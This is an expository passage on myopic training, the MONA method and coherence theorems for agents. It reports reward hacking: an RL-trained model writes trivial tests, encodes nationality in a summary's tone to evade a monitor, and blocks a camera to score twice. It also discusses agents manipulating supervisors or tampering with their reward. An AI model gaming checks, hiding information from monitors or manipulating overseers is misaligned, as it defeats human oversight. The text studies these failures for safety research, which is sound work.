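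Behaviour therefore reveals a horizon only when the reward is known. Under the original rewards, selling is worth 3 + γ and planting is worth 10γ, so an agent that plants must have a γ of at least 1/3, but under other rewards it could have any γ. The conversion needs a reward that can depend on the action taken. It can fail if the reward may depend only on the outcome, and this restriction matters for the later theorem about final states.

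### Can a supervisor supply the foresight?

Ngo used the equivalence to argue against training agents myopically. His first objection was the burden it places on supervisors. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could learn from a simple rule for deciding who had won. To train it one move at a time, its developers would have needed to know how good each move was, which he thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. Supervisors can also judge a speech better after seeing the audience's reaction, and ordinary training lets them wait for that reaction before rewarding the speaker.

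He also didn't think this extra work would produce an agent that thinks myopically. If the supervisor's scores equal Q, an agent has to estimate Q to score well, whether its training used γ = 0 or γ = 0.99. In a complicated task, the natural way to estimate Q is to work out what will happen later, so both training methods reward the ability to plan. An agent that learns to plan might also acquire long-term goals, though the equivalence doesn't imply that it will.

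Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence assumes an agent that can't interfere with its training. If an agent can raise its own reward signal at certain times, ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it to reach those times, while myopic training mostly doesn't. But he doubted that an agent would find a way to rewrite its training code by accident. He thought an agent that found one would probably have been looking for it, and that designers would need to prevent the agent from forming that intention.

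Ngo took manipulation of the supervisor more seriously. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the paragraphs that will follow. If the predictions are detailed, the supervisor reads the propaganda in advance, is swayed by it and rewards the plan. If they are vague, they may not be good enough to train a capable agent. For example, a supervisor training an agent to build a rocket would have to know which nuts and bolts will be needed months later. The dilemma holds only if persuading someone takes no more detail than useful work does. Ngo thought that engineering generally depends more on exact detail than persuasion does, but he offered no test of this.

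Hubinger replied that imitation avoids the problem. The supervisor writes its own answer, and training rewards the agent for matching it closely. Nobody evaluates the consequences of the agent's answer, so the agent gains nothing by influencing such an evaluation. The agent can still do well on long-term tasks if the supervisor's answers take the long term into account. For difficult tasks, Hubinger had in mind an idealised supervisor called HCH, a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, each with the same help. Ngo accepted the logic but doubted that imitation would compete with other methods. He also asked why training would produce an agent that aims to match the supervisor, when an agent that shares the supervisor's goal would often give the same answers. Hubinger's best evidence for a difference was that an imitator would copy the supervisor's quirks while an agent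 pursuing the goal would drop them, though this distinguishes the two only where the supervisor has quirks.

Rohin Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but he defended the training because he expected mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in reward. In a well-known failure, a program learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person approving each action would never have approved of the circling.

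Suppose a faulty sensor adds 100 to the reward in one state. An agent with γ = 0.9 that is ten steps away values the error at 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, and will change its route to reach that state. If a supervisor mistakenly adds 100 to the approval for one action in one state, an agent with γ = 0 will take that action if it is already there, but has no incentive to go there. Ngo replied that approvals for different actions are not independent. A supervisor who wrongly expects a very good outcome in ten steps will approve of all ten steps that lead to it, so the agent with γ = 0 will make the same mistake as the far-sighted one.

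Shah and Ngo came to agree that their main disagreement was over whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought they often can, because much human judgement relies on learned habits and rules. He also assumed a supervisor more capable than the agent, perhaps a person assisted by other AI systems. Ngo thought that training an agent to find new strategies would force the supervisor to go back to judging outcomes. As a compromise, he suggested letting the supervisor watch a whole run before scoring each action separately, which he called "semi-myopia". This makes scoring easier, but he conceded that it also gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate the scores.

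### MONA and its three environments

Shah was the senior author of the first substantial experimental test, which Farquhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their method is called MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximises

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the ordinary reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. If r_A equals the discounted value of the next state, the sum is Q, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then follows the best policy for the original rewards. If the estimate instead assumes that a fallible expert will take over after this step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can always copy the expert's action, and departs from it only for something better.

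MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want, and it is multi-step if at least two of the steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. A MONA agent can predict that a first step would make a later hack possible, but that step gets no credit for the later reward. MONA doesn't address the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

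In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the later reward for passing code. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was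 too good at these problems for training to improve it, and they think this instruction affected what it explored.

The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the agent given ordinary training scored higher. The monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either case. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the labels accepted, than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the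 nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't change.

This result is limited evidence about the quality of approval, because the model rarely mentioned nationality even before training and the monitor had little to correct. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The experiment shows that passing the final reward back to the summary creates a hidden code and that cutting this link prevents it, but not that an overseer can teach a difficult first step through approval.

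In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that solved the task as intended, so MONA's success with perfect approval nearly follows from how the approval was constructed. In more informative experiments, they added random noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Hacking appeared as the horizon grew further. An agent that began training with a policy of always hacking also unlearned the hack under MONA.

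Farquhar and colleagues also report an environment that didn't work as a test of MONA, because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes explored such arrangements but always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

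### What the safety costs

MONA gives up some reward almost by definition, because ordinary training optimises total reward directly. The loss is harmless when that reward would have come from a hack, but MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Experts came to think AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was brilliant, but they first took it for a blunder, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

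A designer could allow a few steps of ordinary optimisation to recover some performance, but a longer horizon doesn't always help. The MONA paper includes a three-step problem with two paths. The rewards on one are 1, −10 and 100, which total 91, and those on the other are −1, 10 and −100, which total −91. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path, while an agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one. An agent that looks all three steps ahead also takes the good path. Similarly, a short horizon can't guarantee safety, because an agent may take the first step of a hack if that step happens to look good by itself.

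How the overseer forms its approval matters at least as much. In the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the frozen copy, although its own optimisation was still myopic. This supports Ngo's claim that judging actions by their real consequences brings manipulation back. In the programming task, the approval was crude and did not depend on the final code, yet MONA still produced better programs than ordinary training. Approval can therefore be useful without tracking consequences closely, at least in a two-step task where the first step is easy to judge.

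Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of constructing approval on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves of actions that would help. Further along, it delegates the prediction to someone more capable or runs a simulation. At the far end, it watches the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave it to others to find the best point on this scale for realistic tasks.

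*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt to explore the scale. It replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers that learned from sample runs to predict intended behaviour and hacking. For comparison, Heath took the original results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released and did not repeat their training.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
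|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath ran most settings only once. His best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and usually failed at the task. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking may only mean that the agent had learned very little.

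## A theorem about agents that value only the final state, 2024

In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that if any utility function is allowed, every behaviour maximises one, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises utility. Rewards that make a short-sighted agent act like a far-sighted one are a special case of this problem. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell offered a theorem that avoids it by letting utility depend only on the state at the end of the run.

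### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) accepted that a machine far more capable than people would look to them like an expected utility maximiser, but denied that it must have goals. Shah was examining a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, such a machine would look like an expected utility maximiser because it would notice any inconsistency in its choices that people could notice, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous if their goals are even slightly wrong.

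His argument is a construction. Take any policy, which chooses some action after each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses a after h, and 0 otherwise

The policy receives 1 at every step and no other policy does better, so it maximises U however it behaves. If some actions end the run early, a different policy might survive longer and receive more 1s. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy prevents this.

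Shah gives three examples: a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. All three maximise expected utility under his construction, and nobody can exploit them, but none pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. Such an agent could be intelligent if part of it predicted the future accurately without affecting its actions.

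The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude these agents because most of its axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and an observer can always satisfy that requirement by ranking the history that happened above all others. Shah granted that the theorem has more content when outcomes are states of the world at one moment. But he thought that utilities over such states leave out things people care about, and he saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have utilities of this kind. He did expect an agent with an explicit utility function to have goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions mostly lead to goal-directed behaviour.

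The construction also shows that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others might wrongly give 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, and the only harm from that error would be the stubbed toe. The claim that small errors lead to catastrophe is plausible for functions that misjudge some broad feature of the world, but these are a small and special subset of all utility functions.

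### Pressure from conflicting preferences

A reply from the following year, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the argument as technically sound but held that it left out a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) proposed such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agreed that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but argued that coherence can still make some behaviours more likely than others, and that behaviour alone does not settle whether an agent is coherent. For example, a creature whose twitching frustrates its preferences has a reason to change, even if an observer can invent a utility function that the twitching maximises.

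In one of her examples, a shopping program buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7-a-week membership with morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and has lost the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the program wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, but weighs these differently in different comparisons, it has given money away for nothing. It then has reason to weigh them the same way each time. An observer could also suppose that the program simply likes agreeing to things, in which case its choices would not be a mistake.

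Grace compares this with two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an agent in conflict with itself may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more consistent competitors may displace it.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to stay much the same but waste less. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will more probably settle on twelve than acquire an unrelated desire. Once an agent stops working against itself, it moves the world further in the direction it already favoured, so she expects more coherent agents to be more goal-directed on average. She offers these as plausible guesses, without measurements.

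The strength of the pressure on agents to become coherent is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, sets out the conditions under which an agent would make itself more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences. The realistic loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must respond by becoming more consistent rather than by inferring that losing money is good because it approved of every exchange. The summary allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

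Her reply depends on the agent having internal preferences that differ from those an observer might read into its behaviour. She admits that it is unclear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and suggests it might depend on whether the mechanism tends to favour certain outcomes in many circumstances. But that tendency is also a fact about behaviour, so Shah's question of which outcomes an observer may consider arises again.

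The pressure toward coherence also acts on conflicts among an agent's preferences, and a short-sighted agent need not have any. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are coherent, so it has no internal reason to change them. The same is true of a strictly myopic agent with settled tastes. Its makers may want it to look further ahead, but they would be correcting a difference between its preferences and their own.

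### Checking stored values without knowing the goal

Wentworth instead restricted what utility may depend on, which requires no assumption about what is inside the agent. His *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) starts with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers to avoid recalculating them. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. If the program has stored 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we know that something is wrong without looking at any other entry. If the first two entries are right and every later one passes this check, the whole list is right.

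He then applies the idea to a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would leave the range does nothing. Only the number after the tenth turn scores points. Let V(n, t) be the best final score that the player can still reach with the number n after t turns. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so a correct table of values must satisfy

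V(23, 5) = max[ V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6) ]

This is the Bellman condition with a discount factor of 1 and no reward before the end. The scores of the final numbers appear nowhere in it. They enter only at t = 10, where V(n, 10) is the score of n. One turn earlier, three players with different goals would store these values:

| Goal | Score of 22 | Score of 23 | Score of 25 | Score of 70 | V(23, 9) |
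|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish as high as possible | 22 | 23 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| Finish as low as possible | −22 | −23 | −25 | −70 | −22 |
| Finish as near 24 as possible | −2 | −1 | −1 | −46 | −1 |

In each row the last entry is the highest of the four scores before it. An inspector who finds 80 in the last column of the first row knows that the table is faulty without knowing the player's goal. As Wentworth puts it, the conditions are a property of the environment and not of the agent's goals.

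He adds that a system whose stored values fail these checks does not maximise any utility function over the final state, but a system can fail them and still maximise one. Suppose we add 10 to every entry for turn 5. The table then fails the checks between turns 4 and 5 and between turns 5 and 6. But the player only compares entries for the same turn, so its choices don't change. An error does harm only if it changes which option looks best, so it is safer to test the choices themselves.

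The checks also lose their force if the player can earn points along the way. Replying to a reader, Wentworth showed that for any table of values, however arbitrary, some short-term reward makes the table correct. In a form that depends only on the state x and the time t, the reward is

u(x, t) = V(x, t) − max over x′ of V(x′, t + 1)

where x′ runs over the states that the agent can reach in one step. (He printed the two terms the other way round, which reverses the sign.) The faulty entry of 80 becomes correct if holding 23 on turn 9 earns 10 points, because 10 + 70 = 80. Starting from the last turn and working backwards, we can excuse every error in the table in the same way. Ngo's conversion of a supervisor's scores into long-run values has the same form. If short-term reward is forbidden, u must be 0 everywhere, and the formula turns back into the check.

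### From stored values to choices

Many agents store no values, so Wentworth asks whether a given policy could have come from any table of values that passes the checks. The answer depends on how the policy must treat ties. His strict rule requires it to choose at random between options of equal value, while his lenient rule requires only that it never choose a lower-valued option over a higher-valued one.

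Every policy passes under the lenient rule, because a table with the same number in every entry rules nothing out, so the rule is informative only if we exclude that table. The strict rule needs no exclusion, but it rejects some policies that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose an agent can reach a pizza through the hall or the kitchen, and neither room leads anywhere else. The two rooms have equal value whatever the pizza is worth, so an agent that always goes through the hall fails the strict rule because it never chooses between them at random. The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell published four months later uses the lenient rule.

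### The theorem and its proof

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024) concerns a deterministic MDP that ends at a known time T. The agent's policy may depend on the state and the time, but only the state at time T has value. The value of finishing in state x is v(x). If v is uniform, meaning the same for every final state, then every policy is optimal because all policies achieve the same value.

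Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal for uniform values and for no others. They identify these as the policies whose choices between final states are inconsistent in a way that links all the final states together. Their proof works through equations between the values of pairs of states. A diagram of arrows gives the result more directly:

1. Pick a state s and a time t, follow the policy from there to the end, and note the final state A.
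2. Find every other final state B that the agent could have reached from s in the time left.
3. Draw an arrow from A to each B.
4. Repeat this for every state and every time.

An arrow from A to B means that the agent finished in A at least once when it could have finished in B. By the theorem, a policy is optimal for some non-uniform values exactly when at least one final state cannot be reached from another by following one or more arrows.

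The proof starts with optimality, which requires that from every state and time, the policy finish in a state worth at least as much as any other it could have reached. Therefore v(A) ≥ v(B) for every arrow from A to B.

Suppose that the arrows form a path from every final state to every other. Values never rise along a path, so for any final states A and B, the path from A to B gives v(A) ≥ v(B), and the path back gives v(B) ≥ v(A). Therefore v(A) = v(B), and all final states have the same value.

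Now suppose that there are two final states A and B with no path from A to B. Let A and every state reachable from it by following arrows have the value 0, and let all other states, including B, have the value 1. No arrow leads from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, because any state one arrow away from a state reachable from A is also reachable from A. Values therefore never rise along an arrow, so the policy is optimal for these non-uniform values, which completes the proof.

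Wentworth and Lorell construct a finer set of values. They group final states whose values the policy forces to be equal, then number the groups in an order that agrees with the remaining arrows (a topological sort). The number of groups is the largest number of different values consistent with the policy. If there is only one group, the agent can't prefer any final state to another, but it might have a complete ranking if each state is in its own group.

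The theorem is non-trivial only because it requires the policy to be optimal from every state and time, including those the agent would never reach by its own choices. If we watch only a single run, all the arrows start at the state where that run finished, so a value of 1 for that state and 0 for the rest will always fit. Shah's objection therefore applies to final-state values too when we see only one run. The theorem avoids the objection by assuming that we know what the agent would have done from every other state and time.

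### An agent that never moves

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a policy that always stays in the same state, in an environment where every state is available at every step. Suppose the states are a hall, a library and a kitchen. An agent that starts in the hall finishes there, although it could have finished in either of the other rooms, so arrows run from the hall to both. The same holds for the library and the kitchen, which gives six arrows connecting every pair of rooms in both directions. The policy therefore fits only if the agent values all three rooms equally. If it valued some rooms more than others, it would leave at least one of them.

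A policy of always walking to the library produces only the arrows from the library to the hall and from the library to the kitchen. Any values that rank the library highest fit these arrows.

Staying put doesn't always fail, however. On a staircase where the agent can stay where it is or go down, but can't climb, an agent that never moves finishes on its starting step when it could have finished on a lower one, so all the arrows point downwards. Its policy is optimal for an agent that wants to finish as high as possible, so it passes, as would a ball resting on a stair. It makes the same choice as the agent in the three rooms, but because it can't climb, its behaviour can't show that it doesn't care about height.

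### Cookie, carrot and pizza

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives another case. An agent exchanges a cookie for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie. It also exchanges a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. Suppose that these are the only options and that the agent makes the same exchanges at every step.

| Starts with | Result of one exchange | Alternatives | Result of two exchanges | Alternatives |
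|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | carrot | cookie | pizza | cookie, carrot |
| Carrot | pizza | carrot | cookie | carrot, pizza |
| Pizza | cookie | pizza | carrot | cookie, pizza |

If the run lasts for one exchange, the arrows go from carrot to cookie, from cookie to pizza and from pizza to carrot. They form a loop, so we can get from any snack to any other, and all three must have equal value. Wentworth's strict rule leads to a contradiction, because the carrot would have to be worth more than the cookie, the cookie more than the pizza and the pizza more than the carrot.

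This case shows a gap in Wentworth and Lorell's definition of inconsistency. They call a preference between A and B inconsistent if the policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, and they link such pairs into chains. But in the one-exchange run, the agent never chooses both ways between the same two snacks. It chooses between cookie and carrot only when it has a cookie, and it always takes the carrot. Under a literal reading of the definition, there is no inconsistency here, although only uniform values fit. Later in the proof, they treat any cycle of preferences as another inconsistency, so they evidently mean to include longer cycles. The theorem is correct on that reading, and the arrows already include those cycles.

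In a longer run, the pairs of opposite choices arise on their own. With two exchanges, an agent that starts with a cookie ends with a pizza when it could have kept the cookie, and one that starts with a carrot ends with a cookie when it could have had a pizza. With three exchanges, the agent always ends with what it started with, so its arrows are the same as those of an agent that never moves, even though it made an exchange at every step.

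A cycle forces equal values only on the options it contains. Suppose there is also a lemon, which the agent always exchanges for a cookie and never accepts. An arrow could lead from the lemon to something it could have been exchanged for only if a run ended with the lemon, and no run does if at least one exchange remains. Values of 1 for the cookie, carrot and pizza and 0 for the lemon fit the policy, so the policy passes the test despite its circular choices.

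The theorem needs only an environment that offers choices, not a trader who charges the agent fees or tries to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as an advantage over money pumps, since people often reply to those that they will never meet such a trader. The theorem still implies a kind of loss. If a policy fails the test, then for any non-uniform values over final states, there is some starting point from which the agent could have reached a better final state. This is a loss only to an agent that values only the final state.

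The test also uses only the agent's choices, which is what "revealed preference" means. The agent described earlier always takes the egg with an extra dollar over the egg alone, but may choose either way between the album and each of them. If it takes the album over the egg with the dollar from one state, and the egg alone over the album from another, the three options form a loop and must have equal value. Thornley would say this agent has a gap in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell reply to such claims that the agent still has revealed preferences, and that coherence arguments apply to those. Both can be right, because the theorem establishes that no ranking of final states explains the agent's choices, but not whether the agent has made a mistake.

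### What a failed test reveals about foresight

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a policy that fails the test can be maximising utility only if it is myopic, meaning that relatively short-range objectives dominate its choices. The behaviour of the agent that never moves, for example, can't be explained by any goal about where it finishes, but a reward of 1 for each step without moving explains it completely. They think people who complain that everything maximises some utility function are usually overlooking this restriction on what the utility function is about. They exempt Shah, who says he knew the point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different one.

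They compare the situation with electric fields. If positive and negative charges can be anywhere, practically any field is possible, so we can't rule out a field just by looking at it. But in a vacuum, away from all the charges, a field must satisfy strict equations, which we can check without knowing where the charges are. The charges correspond to what the agent values directly, and the vacuum corresponds to the time before the agent reaches what it values. In Wentworth's formula, the short-term reward u(x, t) is the amount by which a value fails its check, just as the charge at a point is proportional to the amount by which the field there fails the vacuum equation.

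The inference that an agent has short-range objectives because it fails the test is less secure than the theorem. A night watchman who walks from the hall to the library to the kitchen and back to the hall makes the same moves as the agent with the snacks, so he fails the test too. We could describe him as wanting, at every step, only to be in the next room, but he may equally want every room to be visited by morning, which is a goal about the whole night. Wentworth acknowledges that an agent that fails may be maximising a utility function over whole trajectories, and sets this possibility aside because such functions can explain anything. That is a good reason to leave them out of a test, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a goal is short-sighted. An agent may also fail because it cares only about the final state and makes mistakes.

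Passing the test doesn't prove foresight either, because a strictly myopic agent can pass it. For example, a path might have three places in a row: a low hill of height 2, a dip of height 1 and a high hill of height 3. A strictly myopic agent moves at each step to the highest place within one step, or stays if it is already there. It stays on the low hill, because the only alternative is the dip. From the dip it climbs the high hill and stays there. An agent can get from either hill to the other in two steps, so arrows connect the hills in both directions and the hills must have equal value. But the myopic agent never finishes in the dip if it has a step left, so no arrow leads out of the dip, and the dip may be worth less. The policy is therefore optimal for an agent that wants to finish on a hill and doesn't mind which.

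This agent gives no weight to anything beyond the next step, yet it behaves exactly as a far-sighted agent with an undemanding goal would. The test does rule out that the agent is maximising its final height, because an agent with that goal would cross the dip from the low hill. The theorem is most informative when someone proposes a particular goal or when the policy allows very few distinctions between final states.

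### Policies that are nearly optimal

Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem extends easily from perfectly optimal policies to those that come within some margin ε (epsilon) of the best, which matters because real agents make mistakes. An inconsistent choice then implies that two values differ by at most ε, rather than that they are equal. They leave the details to the reader, who can work them out from the arrows.

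Suppose the agent, from every state and time, finishes in a state worth at most ε less than the best it could have reached. An arrow from A to B then means v(A) ≥ v(B) − ε. Values may now rise along an arrow, but by no more than ε, and along a path of k arrows by no more than kε. Let the worst final state be worth 0 and the best 1. If the shortest path from the worst to the best has k arrows, then kε must be at least 1, so ε is at least 1/k.

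In the one-exchange snack run, the path from carrot to pizza goes through the cookie and has two arrows. Values of 0 for the carrot, 1/2 for the cookie and 1 for the pizza keep the worst loss down to 1/2. The agent loses 1/2 when it gives up a cookie for a carrot, loses 1/2 again when it gives up a pizza for a cookie, and gains 1 when it gives up a carrot for a pizza. The same calculation works for other policies:

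| Policy | Arrows from worst to best, at most | Smallest possible worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never move, every state available | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle of 3 options, one exchange | 2 | 1/2 |
| Cycle of 100 options, one exchange | 99 | 1/99 |

The approximate theorem therefore gives strong grounds for ruling out an agent that never moves, since such an agent must sometimes give up the entire difference between the best and worst outcomes. It is less useful for ruling out long cycles. Rabinowicz's person who ranks a hundred options by a hundred criteria could care a great deal about the result and still lose only about 1 per cent of what is at stake in any one exchange. An observer who allowed for errors of that size could not tell such a person from a nearly perfect maximiser.

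The result changes if the run lasts for 99 exchanges. Every option is then available from every starting point, and the agent that always exchanges finishes one place behind where it began in the cycle. Each option is now the result of some run in which all the others were available, so a single arrow leads from the worst option to the best, and the smallest possible worst loss rises from 1/99 to 1. Wentworth and Lorell mention that the permitted error over a run may be the sum of the errors permitted at each step. Errors of 1/99 over 99 steps add up to 1, so an inconsistency that is barely noticeable in one choice can, over a long series, lose the agent everything it values in the final state.

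## Objections to the final-state theorem and replies, 2024 to 2026

Readers of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* mostly accepted its proof but questioned how widely the theorem applies. The theorem compares an agent's choices from different starting points that can lead to the same final states. This requires different routes to reach the same state, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that in some environments they never do.

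### Environments in which routes never meet

Byrnes considered an environment shaped like a tree. The agent starts at the root and the branches never rejoin, so there is exactly one route to each final state. Any path the agent takes is therefore the path an agent would take if it wanted to reach that endpoint.

A stronger result covers the agent's choices at every branch, including branches it never visits. The final state the agent reaches by following its policy throughout is assigned the highest value. Every other final state is assigned a lower value the later the route to it last departs from the policy. From any point in the tree, following the policy adds no departures, while every other route adds one later than any already made. The policy therefore always leads to the best final state still available, so on a tree every policy passes the test.

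A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noticed that a language model's environment consists of trees if the state is the text so far and each action adds a word fragment, because two different texts can never turn into the same text. Suppose a model writes two words, each "yes" or "no", and its policy is to begin with "yes" and then write the opposite of whatever the first word was.

| Final text | Last departure from the policy | Value |
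|---|---|---|
| yes no | none | 2 |
| no yes | first word | 1 |
| yes yes | second word | 0 |
| no no | second word | 0 |

If the first word is "no", the best text still available is "no yes", and the policy produces it. Any other rule for choosing the words would pass the test in the same way, so the test can't distinguish a model with a plan from one that writes nonsense.

One reader found the theorem unsatisfying and suspected that it also holds for models that choose their words at random. It doesn't if we require exact optimality, because a model that gives every word some probability can produce any text, so every text would have to be as good as the best one. The same model therefore meets the requirement if it always writes its most probable word and fails it if it samples, and neither result shows whether the model plans.

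Different routes can lead to the same state when a program acts on something other than a growing text. For example, a program that edits a file can type a sentence and then delete it, leaving the file unchanged. Whether the theorem is trivial therefore depends on what we count as the state.

### Writing the route into the state

One commenter on the theorem imagined a building with a front door and a side door, both leading to Prize Room A and Prize Room B. An agent goes to Room A from the front door and to Room B from the side door. If only the room matters, the agent has chosen each room when it could have had the other, so the rooms must have equal value.

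The commenter then let the final state record the agent's route and added 3 points for going straight ahead. Suppose Room A is worth 5 points and Room B is worth 4. Room A is straight ahead from the front door, and Room B is straight ahead from the side door.

| Final state | Room | Going straight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A from the front door | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Room B from the front door | 4 | 0 | 4 |
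| Room A from the side door | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Room B from the side door | 4 | 3 | 7 |

There are now four final states instead of two, and the agent can reach each from only one door, so its choices no longer conflict and both are the best available.

It is often reasonable to include some history in the description of a state. A commenter on *What do people mean when they say that something will become more* (2025), an essay on utility maximisers, tends to pick whichever fruit they haven't eaten recently from a bowl of cherries, plums and oranges. An observer who records only the fruit may see circular preferences, but one who also records the previous choices will see a taste for variety. The commenter added that a train company isn't exploiting a commuter who pays to travel to work and then pays to travel home, and concluded that we can learn nothing from behaviour without knowing the motive.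 That conclusion is too strong, because a few weeks of records would support the variety hypothesis over many others.

It is hard to decide how much history the state should include. If it includes all of it, no two routes lead to the same state, so the environment becomes a tree and every policy passes the theorem's test. Philosophers faced the same problem when they considered counting Machina's forgone risks as part of an outcome.

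Byrnes asked whether the real world is already like this. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the world on 1 January 2050 will contain traces of everything that happened before. A preference for never using one's little finger could then be restated as a preference about the exact speeds of an enormous number of air molecules on that date. Byrnes considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same result. Another commenter added that a small action may eventually have a large, visible effect, but an agent can't choose the action for that effect because nobody can predict what it will be.

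A permanent record would be harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent cares about what a history ledger contains on 1 January 2050. If the agent can break into the ledger, it can act as it likes for 25 years and then change the entries, so different routes still lead to the same final state. If nobody can alter the ledger, every act leaves a permanent mark. Byrnes would then say that the agent cares about its conduct, and that the ledger is only a way to give it that concern. The distinction is sensible because the entries matter to such an agent only as records of what it did.

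### How much of the run must be free of reward

The commenter who described the two doors also asked about an agent rewarded both halfway through the run and at the end. If every later state contains a copy of the halfway state, a utility function over final states can include both rewards. Wentworth agreed that the theorem extends to this case, and to occasional rewards in general. But he said the theorem has substantial implications only if there is a lot of "empty space", meaning long stretches without reward.

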